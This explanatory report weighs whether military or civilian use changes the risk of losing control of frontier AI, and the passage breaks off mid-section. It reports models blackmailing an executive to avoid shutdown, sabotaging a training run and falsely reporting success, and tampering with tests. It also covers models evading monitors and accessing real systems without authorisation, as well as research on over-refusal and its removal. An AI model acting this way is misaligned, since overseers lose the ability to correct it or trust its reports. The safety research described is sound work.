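# Whether the risk of losing control of frontier AI depends on military or civilian purpose

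## What loss of control means and what makes a model military

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, and armed forces now run some of the same ones that businesses do. People who worry about losing control of such a model disagree on whether its purpose affects the risk. Some think it does not, because the danger comes from how capable a model is and how its developers trained it, so a hospital and an army that use the same model face the same risk. Others think military use increases the risk, because armed forces connect models to weapons and command systems. A third group thinks military use reduces the risk, because armed forces control their systems more tightly than companies do. The answer matters for proposals to create an international AI agency with authority over civilian models only, such as the one in *International Governance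 of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023).

### Definitions and degrees of loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system whose actions do serious harm. Published definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the research for which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It reserves the term for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU AI Act, sets a lower threshold. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify,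 or shut down a model".

The same event can count as loss of control under the Code but not under the safety report. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give the example of a coding system that wiped an entire production database after its users had told it to change nothing. The users could not reliably direct the system, so on a literal reading of the Code they had lost control of it. But they regained control easily, so the case does not count under the safety report. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such minor cases. The Code lists loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and the deletion of one database meets neither condition.

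The 2025 edition of the safety report required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether loss of control includes cases where recovery is possible but very costly. The 2026 edition includes them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new wording and bases its whole incident response scheme on the difference between very costly and impossible recovery. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase but also covers cases where people passively cede control, as well as those where a system actively undermines it. Bengio and colleagues deal with passive loss separately, under human autonomy. The difference matters for armed forces because headquarters staff who approve whatever a model recommends could cede control without the model resisting anyone.

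Stix and colleagues read 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate their economic cost. They placed those 12 by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and distinguished three degrees of loss of control.

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm but are easy to contain. The deleted database is one. Another is a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without the user's consent, when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
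- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. An AI system that escalates a military conflict until both sides are bombing each other would belong here, since the devastation would in most cases stay within some region and eventually end.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects humanity as a whole. The example is human extinction.

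Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict, and none was a deviation. Stix and colleagues conclude that deviation should not count as loss of control. They draw the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage, an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, but warn that none of their boundaries is exact. They also used one cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot separate a terrible event that ends quickly from a milder one that nobody can stop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses numbered levels, with Level 5 for a fundamental compromise of control in which corrective measures no longer work. It describes loss of control as likely to happen gradually. Stix and colleagues similarly worry that the moment at which people lost control may be hard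 to identify, even while the harm is building.

Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find loss of control implausible while others take even extinction seriously. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems were not yet capable of it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) finds such scenarios only weakly plausible, but still recommends that governments monitor the capabilities that would enable them. Even people who think the risk is very low can disagree about whether a military purpose raises it.

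### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A frontier model is a neural network, which is software made of layers of simple processing nodes that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between nodes has a strength, or weight, and the weights together make up what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes on its training examples, so developers do not write the model's behaviour line by line. Bengio and colleagues stress that developers cannot fully predict the resulting behaviour.

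Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. In post-training, developers may fine-tune the model by training it further on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training also includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse some requests.

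The trained model is only one component of what people use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other software. An AI agent adds tools and memory to a model so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with much less supervision.

Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a defence ministry has a strong reason to adapt an existing model instead of pretraining its own. The adapted model starts with any flaws left by the original pretraining. The European Commission's Code reflects this practice by treating copies fine-tuned for different purposes, or fitted with different tools or safeguards, as versions of one model.

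### Three senses of "military"

A model may be military because of who built it, what its developers trained it to do, or where people use it. Writers easily shift between these criteria. Trager and colleagues count an AI system as civilian unless a state built it, under its own direct authority, for sensitive work such as defence or espionage, which is mainly a test of who built it. Elsewhere in the paper, they base the distinction on "the application context of the technology", which is a test of use.

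The two tests give opposite answers for a case that is now ordinary. In May 2026 the US Defense Department, also called the War Department, announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, would deploy their AI on its classified networks. These networks are at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 handles information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Level 7 handles highly restricted data.

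OpenAI published its own terms in February in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The department may use the system for all lawful purposes. The models run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI operates, and the company wrote that it was not supplying models with the "guardrails off" or without safety training. Such a model is civilian if classified by its builder, a private company, and at least partly civilian if classified by its training, which included safety training. It is military if classified by its use, because soldiers and intelligence analysts may use it in operations. An agency would have jurisdiction over the model if its founding treaty excluded models built under state authority, but not if the treaty excluded military applications.

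Training is the hardest of these to determine from outside. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts from July 2025 under which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build prototypes for the armed forces for up to $200 million. Those prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks, so a "commercial" model can have undergone considerable military development. The same records contain a request for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). A request is weaker evidence than a test of the delivered model, and OpenAI's statement is a company's description of its own contract. Neither establishes how far the model on the classified network differs from the one the public uses.

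A model with a military label can also do office work. At the end of August 2026 the Pentagon introduced ChatGPT Mil, a version tailored to military needs, which TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* describes as a day-to-day assistant. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the department cleared it for unclassified work. Such a model may even have less reach than civilian models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who could not build agents on the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform or connect it to an inbox, but who did four hours' worth of government work in 20 minutes at home with a paid subscription to Anthropic's Claude.

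A model's use can change while its weights stay the same. By September 2026, after a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models, including all the work on Palantir's Maven system, which went to models from OpenAI and xAI. A Claude model that had been military by use on Maven stopped being so when that work moved, without being retrained.

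Even the category "used by the military" is too broad for judging risk. Stix and colleagues compare two systems used in a military environment, one that only scans and transliterates archival documents and one in active use for targeting, and regard only the targeting system as a high-stakes deployment.

### Taking the risk apart

Who built a model, what it learned in training and where it runs are likely to affect different parts of the risk, so it helps to write the parts down separately:

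*expected harm = chance of a harmful course × chance that access suffices × chance that people fail to stop it × size of the harm*

The harmful course is unintended. It may come from misalignment, where a model pursues something other than what its developers or operators wanted, or from malfunction, a failure with no misaligned goal behind it, such as a software error or a misread input. (Bengio and colleagues use "malfunction" more broadly, to include loss of control.) The model has enough access if its tools, connections and authorisations allow it to do serious harm. People fail to stop it if they notice too late or cannot intervene. Each chance is conditional on the earlier ones, so the chance that people fail to stop a model assumes that it is already on a harmful course and has enough access to do serious harm.

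The two opposite replies can both be partly right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a given year a model has a 1 in 100 chance of taking a harmful course, that its access would then be enough to cause serious harm 1 time in 10, and that people would then fail to stop it 1 time in 5. The chance of serious harm is 1 in 5,000. Suppose that on a military network the model is twice as likely to have enough access, but tighter supervision halves the chance that people fail to stop it. The chance of serious harm is still 1 in 5,000, but if that harm would be ten times as large, the expected harm is also ten times as large.

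This breakdown is only a way to organize the factors. Nobody has measured these chances for any real deployment, and Stix and colleagues decline to estimate the likelihood of the scenarios they collect. The factors also depend on one another, so changing one can change the others. A more capable model may be better at hiding what it does, which makes it harder to stop. It is also more useful, which gives its owners a reason to grant it more access. Stix and colleagues add that a future model might persuade people to extend its access. Competition can also change several factors at once. Bengio and colleagues expect it to put pressure on those who deploy AI to cut back safeguards that are costly or slow to develop.

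Stix and colleagues call a model's capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) intrinsic factors. Extrinsic factors are the model's setting, the access its operators give it, and the oversight they maintain. The European Commission's Code similarly has separate lists for capabilities, for propensities, and for affordances and context, and it puts the level of human oversight in the last of these. Intrinsic factors are copied with the weights, so a copy in a command post starts with the same capabilities as a copy in a bank. A thief who steals the weights gets those capabilities without the owner's access limits or supervision.

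The claim that purpose is irrelevant is therefore most plausible for intrinsic factors, while the two replies to it concern extrinsic ones, namely access and oversight. But the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic factors is not sharp. Fine-tuning for military tasks changes the weights, so military purpose can change the model itself. A model's tendencies also depend partly on its surroundings. Bengio and colleagues describe models that recognise when they are being tested and produce different outputs as a result, so the same weights may behave differently in a laboratory, an office and a war.

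## How misalignment arises in training

The claim that purpose makes no difference is strongest for misalignment, because a model acquires most of its tendencies before anyone decides where to use it. The argument has four premises:

1. Frontier models are general. The same weights can summarise medical records, write software or help to plan an air raid.
2. Training fixes a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do in each kind of situation.
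3. Customers decide on a model's use after its training has finished.
4. Deciding on a use does not change the weights.

If all four are true, a model has the same dispositions whether people call it military or civilian, so an army and a hospital that buy the same misaligned model have the same alignment problem.

The second premise rests on the fact that developers do not choose a model's goals directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal. A defence ministry that trained its own model by the same methods would face the same difficulty.

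### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a person or an automated check scores a model's attempts at a task, and the score is only a substitute for what the developers want. If the model finds a way to score well without doing the task, training reinforces that behaviour too. Researchers call this reward hacking, or specification gaming.

*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, gives the example of a robot arm that researchers tried to train to grasp objects. Human evaluators watched the arm through a camera and gave feedback on its attempts. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was grasping the object. The evaluators mistook this for grasping and approved, so training made the movement more likely even though the arm was not doing what they wanted.

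Language models can likewise learn to pass automated checks on their code through loopholes instead of writing it correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, sometimes altered the tests of its own code so that it appeared to have succeeded, even when its instructions forbade this. CNAS attributes part of the problem to a change in training methods. Until late 2024, most of a model's abilities came from learning to predict text. Since then, a growing share has come from reinforcement learning, which, unlike text prediction, directly rewards completing a task. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were more capable than earlier models and also especially prone to reward hacking. Later models from both companies were even more capable but misbehaved less, so the problem does not always grow with capability.

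Reward hacking matters for loss of control mainly because it can lead to other misaligned behavior. In Anthropic experiments that CNAS describes, models that learned to exploit loopholes in one setting also became more likely to sabotage work, deceive people and cooperate with malicious requests. After standard safety training, the models appeared aligned on prompts like those used in that training but remained misaligned on other tasks. CNAS does not report how large these effects were.

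In the same experiments, when researchers told models during training that exploiting loopholes was acceptable, the models still exploited them but did not become worse in other ways. CNAS's explanation is that these models had not learned to treat this behaviour as misconduct, so they did not learn to misbehave more generally. If that is right, the wider misalignment depends partly on how developers present a task in training, and a buyer who tests only the finished model could miss it.

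### Goal misgeneralisation

A model can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. CNAS describes an agent that researchers trained to cross an obstacle course and reach a coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, so going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand edge as before.

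This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but diverges from it elsewhere. The agent was still good at crossing obstacles. Ordinary unreliability tends to shrink as a system improves, but more skill would only have taken this agent to the wrong place faster. CNAS similarly argues that a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets would get better at finding them as its capabilities improved.

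Neither the arm nor the coin agent recognised that it was doing something its developers did not want. Frontier models are trained on a great deal of text about goals, strategy and deception, and CNAS considers them capable in principle of recognising a conflict with their developers and hiding it. Training may not remove such behaviour once it is present. Anthropic researchers built "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared and harmfully afterwards. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. Because the researchers planted the flaw, the experiment does not show that such flaws arise by accident, but it suggests that an armed force could not count on removing one from a model it had bought.

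### Tests in simulated workplaces

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025, contains the best-known tests of whether general-purpose models act against the people they work for. Researchers put 16 leading models from several developers into fictional companies, gave them harmless goals and access to email, and let them act without human approval. They designed the scenarios so that a model could reach its goal, or avoid replacement, only by doing harm. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and could use this to stop the executive from decommissioning it. Leading models regularly blackmailed the executive.

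Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in more recent models. In one of their scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company whose staff wanted to remove some of a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini had objected, and the project lead had overruled it. Gemini then replaced a data file with zeros, so that the training run appeared normal but did nothing, and reported that the run had "COMPLETED successfully". It admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions.

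Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered covertly in one run, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of its 20 runs, but told the team.

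The differences between models suggest that such behaviour is not an inevitable result of current training methods. But a model that never sabotages the work in 20 runs could still have a true sabotage rate of up to about 16%, by the statistical method that Lynch and colleagues use. They also refined the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different scenario might have brought out the same behaviour in another model.

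The same model can also fail in opposite ways. In a second scenario, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a company founder who was hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, it deleted the payment record at his request and refused only when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. In another run, it passed information from his files to a lawyer and warned the investors after he had told it to stop. Both runs used the same weights, so training determines at most how likely each behavior is.

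### How often models cheat

Blackmail and sabotage are rare enough that researchers have to construct situations to produce them, but cheating on ordinary tasks is easier to count. In December 2026 the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and did not report it.

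InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, also gives results for Anthropic's models and the two worst performers. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
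| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Most of this cheating would do little damage, but the same tendency could matter where the stakes are higher, as Cawley (2026) suggests in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's experiments on the spread of reward hacking give that some support, though they concern what happens during training. Nobody has shown that a model's cheating rate in Gray Swan's scenarios predicts what it would do in a military headquarters.

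The rate of cheating also depends heavily on the task and the instructions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. All five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Forbidding cheating and threatening automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the warnings.

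Other agents can have an even larger effect than instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six frontier models, with about 20,000 agents in all. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect carried over to new problems. Even with no record of what teammates had done, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. Rejecting the first cheat gave little protection. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

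### A score for loss-of-control risk

Cheating is much less serious than loss of control, and a model that cheats may be unable to do serious harm or avoid detection. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to combine these considerations in one number. They used 29 sets of tasks to score 13 frontier models on misaligned motive (such as self-preservation or seeking power), harmful capability (such as skill at cyberattacks), and the ability to evade monitoring. They then multiplied the three scores, reasoning that loss of control requires all three at once.

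The combined scores ran from 0.06 to 0.17, which Huang and colleagues consider too low to enable loss of control. To test whether the scores predict failures, they placed the models in 400 simulated cases and counted a failure only if a model achieved a harmful objective and a monitoring model, GPT-4.1, missed it. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect). The correlation fell to 0.57 when they compared individual scenarios instead of each model's average.

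Capability alone did not explain the ranking. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often, largely because it was less prone to act against its monitors. This is evidence that a model's capability and its training are separate sources of risk, which helps explain why a civilian model could be more dangerous than an equally capable military one, or the reverse.

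The simulated failures are weaker evidence of independent goals than the word "motive" suggests. In one published example, the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys a model) told an agent to hide a copy of attack software before deleting the original. The agent did so, but it was at least partly obeying a bad instruction. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic simulations are needed. They also showed that the scores can help reduce failures. Fine-tuning one model, Qwen3.5-27B, against its particular weaknesses lowered its failure rate from 32% to 25%, and telling the monitor which forms of evasion to expect lowered it to 22%.

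### What contrived tests can show

Sceptics mainly object that these situations are artificial. CNAS cites the blogger nostalgebraist among the critics of the 2025 blackmail tests, and says it is reasonable to complain that the scenarios are unrealistic. The researchers conceded that a real deployment was unlikely to contain so many conspicuous cues at once. Anthropic also wrote in 2025 that it had seen no evidence of agentic misalignment in real deployments. Sceptics can add that Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures, that developers have since greatly reduced the original blackmail behaviour in some models, and that cheating to pass a test is not evidence that a model wants to escape human control.

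These objections are reasons not to treat a test result as a forecast. If a model commits blackmail in most runs of a scenario written to make blackmail attractive, we can't infer how many real companies it would blackmail. A contrived test can still show that a model is capable of a behaviour and that its safety training does not reliably prevent it. Researchers can also use such tests to compare two models, or the same model before and after a change, under identical conditions.

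Good results on misalignment tests are harder to interpret than bad ones, because models increasingly recognise that they are being tested. According to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time on some of these tests that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness. In the 2025 tests, Anthropic also found that a Claude model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real. The newer evidence is less clear. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much.

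In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the related worry that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a developer has made a model safer or merely trained it to do well on the published tests.

Since summer 2026, the evidence has also included harm outside simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate AISI test in which the internet connection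 was deliberate. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and in 9 of 43 runs it took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were switched off, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often the public versions would do the same. They are perhaps better evidence about military cyber work, where a customer may want those safeguards off. They also weaken the sceptics' case in one respect, because a model that believes it is in a simulation can still damage real systems.

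The severity of such incidents has been limited. Anthropic disclosed three of the four cases in July and found the fourth in August, among transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone, and five in which its actions could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these cases effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

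Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low in its *Risk Report* (2026). Its previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

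Jurkovic and colleagues based the review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Their reasoning matters more here than the rating. The limited capability of current models protects military and civilian users alike, and both lose that protection as models improve. A low rating in 2026 therefore gives a military little reason to trust the next model.

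### Where the argument holds

The irrelevance argument applies only to the first factor of expected harm, the chance that an AI system takes a harmful course. Even there, it covers only misalignment, since malfunctions have other causes. It leaves open whether a system's military or civilian purpose affects access, supervision or the size of the harm.

The argument also requires the military and civilian versions to have the same weights. If developers train a version for military tasks, the third and fourth premises are false for that version, and its dispositions may change in unintended ways. Commercial models also differ from one another. The three Gemini models in Gray Swan's results range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so an army and a bank that both use "Gemini" may be using models with very different tendencies. When the Pentagon moved Maven from Claude to models from OpenAI and xAI, it may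 have changed the system's dispositions more than any military label could. Gray Swan's results do not show how much, because the versions on Maven may differ from those it tested.

The second premise needs a qualification even when the weights are identical. Training fixes how a model tends to respond to each situation, while the deployment determines which situations it meets:

*chance of a harmful course = sum over situations of (how often the situation arises × chance of a harmful course in that situation)*

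Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model acts harmfully in 1 in 10,000 familiar tasks and 1 in 100 unfamiliar ones. If 1% of an office's tasks are unfamiliar, the overall rate is about 2 in 10,000. If 20% of a combat headquarters' tasks are unfamiliar, the rate there is about 21 in 10,000, roughly ten times as high, even though both use the same model.

CNAS points out that war is full of deception and rapid change, and that opponents actively try to disrupt AI systems. A model in combat is therefore more likely to meet conditions unlike those of its training, which is how the coin agent's wrong goal was revealed. But this effect depends on the situation rather than on military purpose itself. A model that transcribes documents in a military archive may meet fewer surprises than one that trades on a stock exchange during a crash.

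Some of the behaviour in contrived tests may come from models acting out stories about rogue AI from their training data. CNAS suggests that stories of a military AI turning on its operators could likewise influence models in defence settings. If so, a model could be more likely to be misaligned in a military setting than in a civilian one, even with identical weights, which would be an awkward consequence of the sceptics' case. CNAS says there has been only limited research on whether military settings affect misaligned behaviour. None of the tests above compared the same model in matched military and civilian settings, which would be the most direct way to find out.

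Anthropic's *Risk Report* also does not rule out such an effect. It distinguishes severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and acknowledges as a limitation that forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Tests of the civilian version could reveal a pervasive flaw, which would be present in every copy, but could miss one that appeared only in military contexts, even though the civilian copy contained it too.

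## What changes when a model is trained for military work

The irrelevance argument does not automatically apply to a model that developers have trained further for an army, because the extra training changes its weights. Whether this makes its dispositions worse depends on what the training contains. Teaching a model military abbreviations is unlikely to make it dangerous, but teaching it to stop refusing requests, to deceive or to help kill people might, because training on a narrow task sometimes changes a model's behaviour far outside that task.

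### How military versions differ

Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduced Claude models for agencies that work in classified environments. The models refuse less often when a task involves classified information, understand intelligence and defence documents better, and are better at certain languages and at interpreting cybersecurity data. Anthropic wrote that they had undergone the same safety testing as its other models, but the announcement contains no test results or explanation of how the training differed. In September 2026, Vincent reported early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models across the Pentagon.

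Military customers want fewer refusals. The Pentagon, for example, asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", a request Biddle found in records from a freedom-of-information lawsuit. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models refuse military questions. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military language models and so has an interest in showing that civilian ones are unsuitable. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask but that a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers put these to 31 public models and three military ones. The table gives some of the results.

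| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 96.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, its civilian starting point | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B with refusals removed | 69.5% | 29.0% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% |

Most of the remaining responses were evasive or blank. The veterans chose questions likely to provoke refusals, so these figures do not show how often soldiers would encounter refusals in ordinary work. Still, the results show that a military label is a poor predictor of how often a model refuses. EdgeRunner 20B refused almost exactly as often as the civilian model it came from, despite its military training, while DeepSeek R1, a public model, answered two thirds of the questions.

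When FitzGerald and colleagues removed refusals directly from EdgeRunner 20B, the share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, and its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. Raising the share to 93% reduced that performance by 14%. They therefore want developers to post-train military models without the safety data that causes refusals, while keeping the many safety behaviours that do not obstruct a mission.

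A model that refuses an officer's legitimate question is failing to do what its operator wants, so training it to answer brings it closer to the operator's intentions. The same training makes the model comply more readily when someone with access asks for something illegitimate, but that is misuse rather than misalignment, because a person is still directing the model. The risk of losing control would grow only if the training also changed something else.

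FitzGerald and colleagues did not test for deception or sabotage, but one of their general tests hints at a side effect. In the version that answered 69.5% of the military questions, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built on popular misconceptions, fell by 13%, compared with an average loss of about 2% across their general tests. The model may have become worse at such questions, and a multiple-choice test cannot distinguish that from a greater tendency to mislead.

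### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence that narrow training can have broad effects comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary programming help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers expected. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including that AI should enslave humans and that a user who was tired of her husband should hire a hitman.

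On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice, because saying that AI should rule the world is much easier than acting on it.

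Control experiments by Betley and colleagues are directly relevant to military training. A model trained to stop refusing harmful requests complied with them, but did not become broadly misaligned in the same way as the model trained to write insecure code. The insecure-code model usually still refused explicitly harmful requests but misbehaved elsewhere. In another control, the assistant's code was just as insecure, but the user had explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intent in the training examples matters more than the content of its answers.

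If they are right, the danger would come from training examples in which the assistant harms or misleads the person it is supposed to help. Removing a military model's refusals would not by itself make it act against its operators, nor would training it to do harmful things they openly asked for.

### Models without refusal training

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether a model that had never learned to refuse would be more vulnerable to becoming misaligned through further training. They used a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, trained to answer every question. Before further training, it scored 7% on their misalignment test because it failed in a few narrow areas, such as responding to vulnerable users, but it was not broadly misaligned. They then fine-tuned both this model and the normal GPT-4o on bad advice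 in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. Both became misaligned to a similar degree.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. When Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of another model, o3-mini, for incorrect answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the one with safety training. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own attempts, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning it copies examples it is given.

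This qualifies the reassuring result on refusals. A military model built from the start without refusal training may behave well enough at first, but it could have less protection if its developers later use reinforcement learning with a flawed reward. FitzGerald and colleagues recommend complete post-training without refusal data, which would bring a developer closer to that situation, although they want to keep other safety training that the helpful-only models may have lacked.

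Wang and colleagues also found patterns of activity inside the models that correspond to kinds of character. One of these, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. After further training on only about 200 harmless examples, the insecure-code model no longer gave misaligned answers on their tests.

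### The dispute over its cause

The persona explanation is popular, but the cause "remains contested", according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes three families of explanation. One appeals to a misaligned persona already present in the model, another to the intent that the training data imply, and the third to the training process itself.

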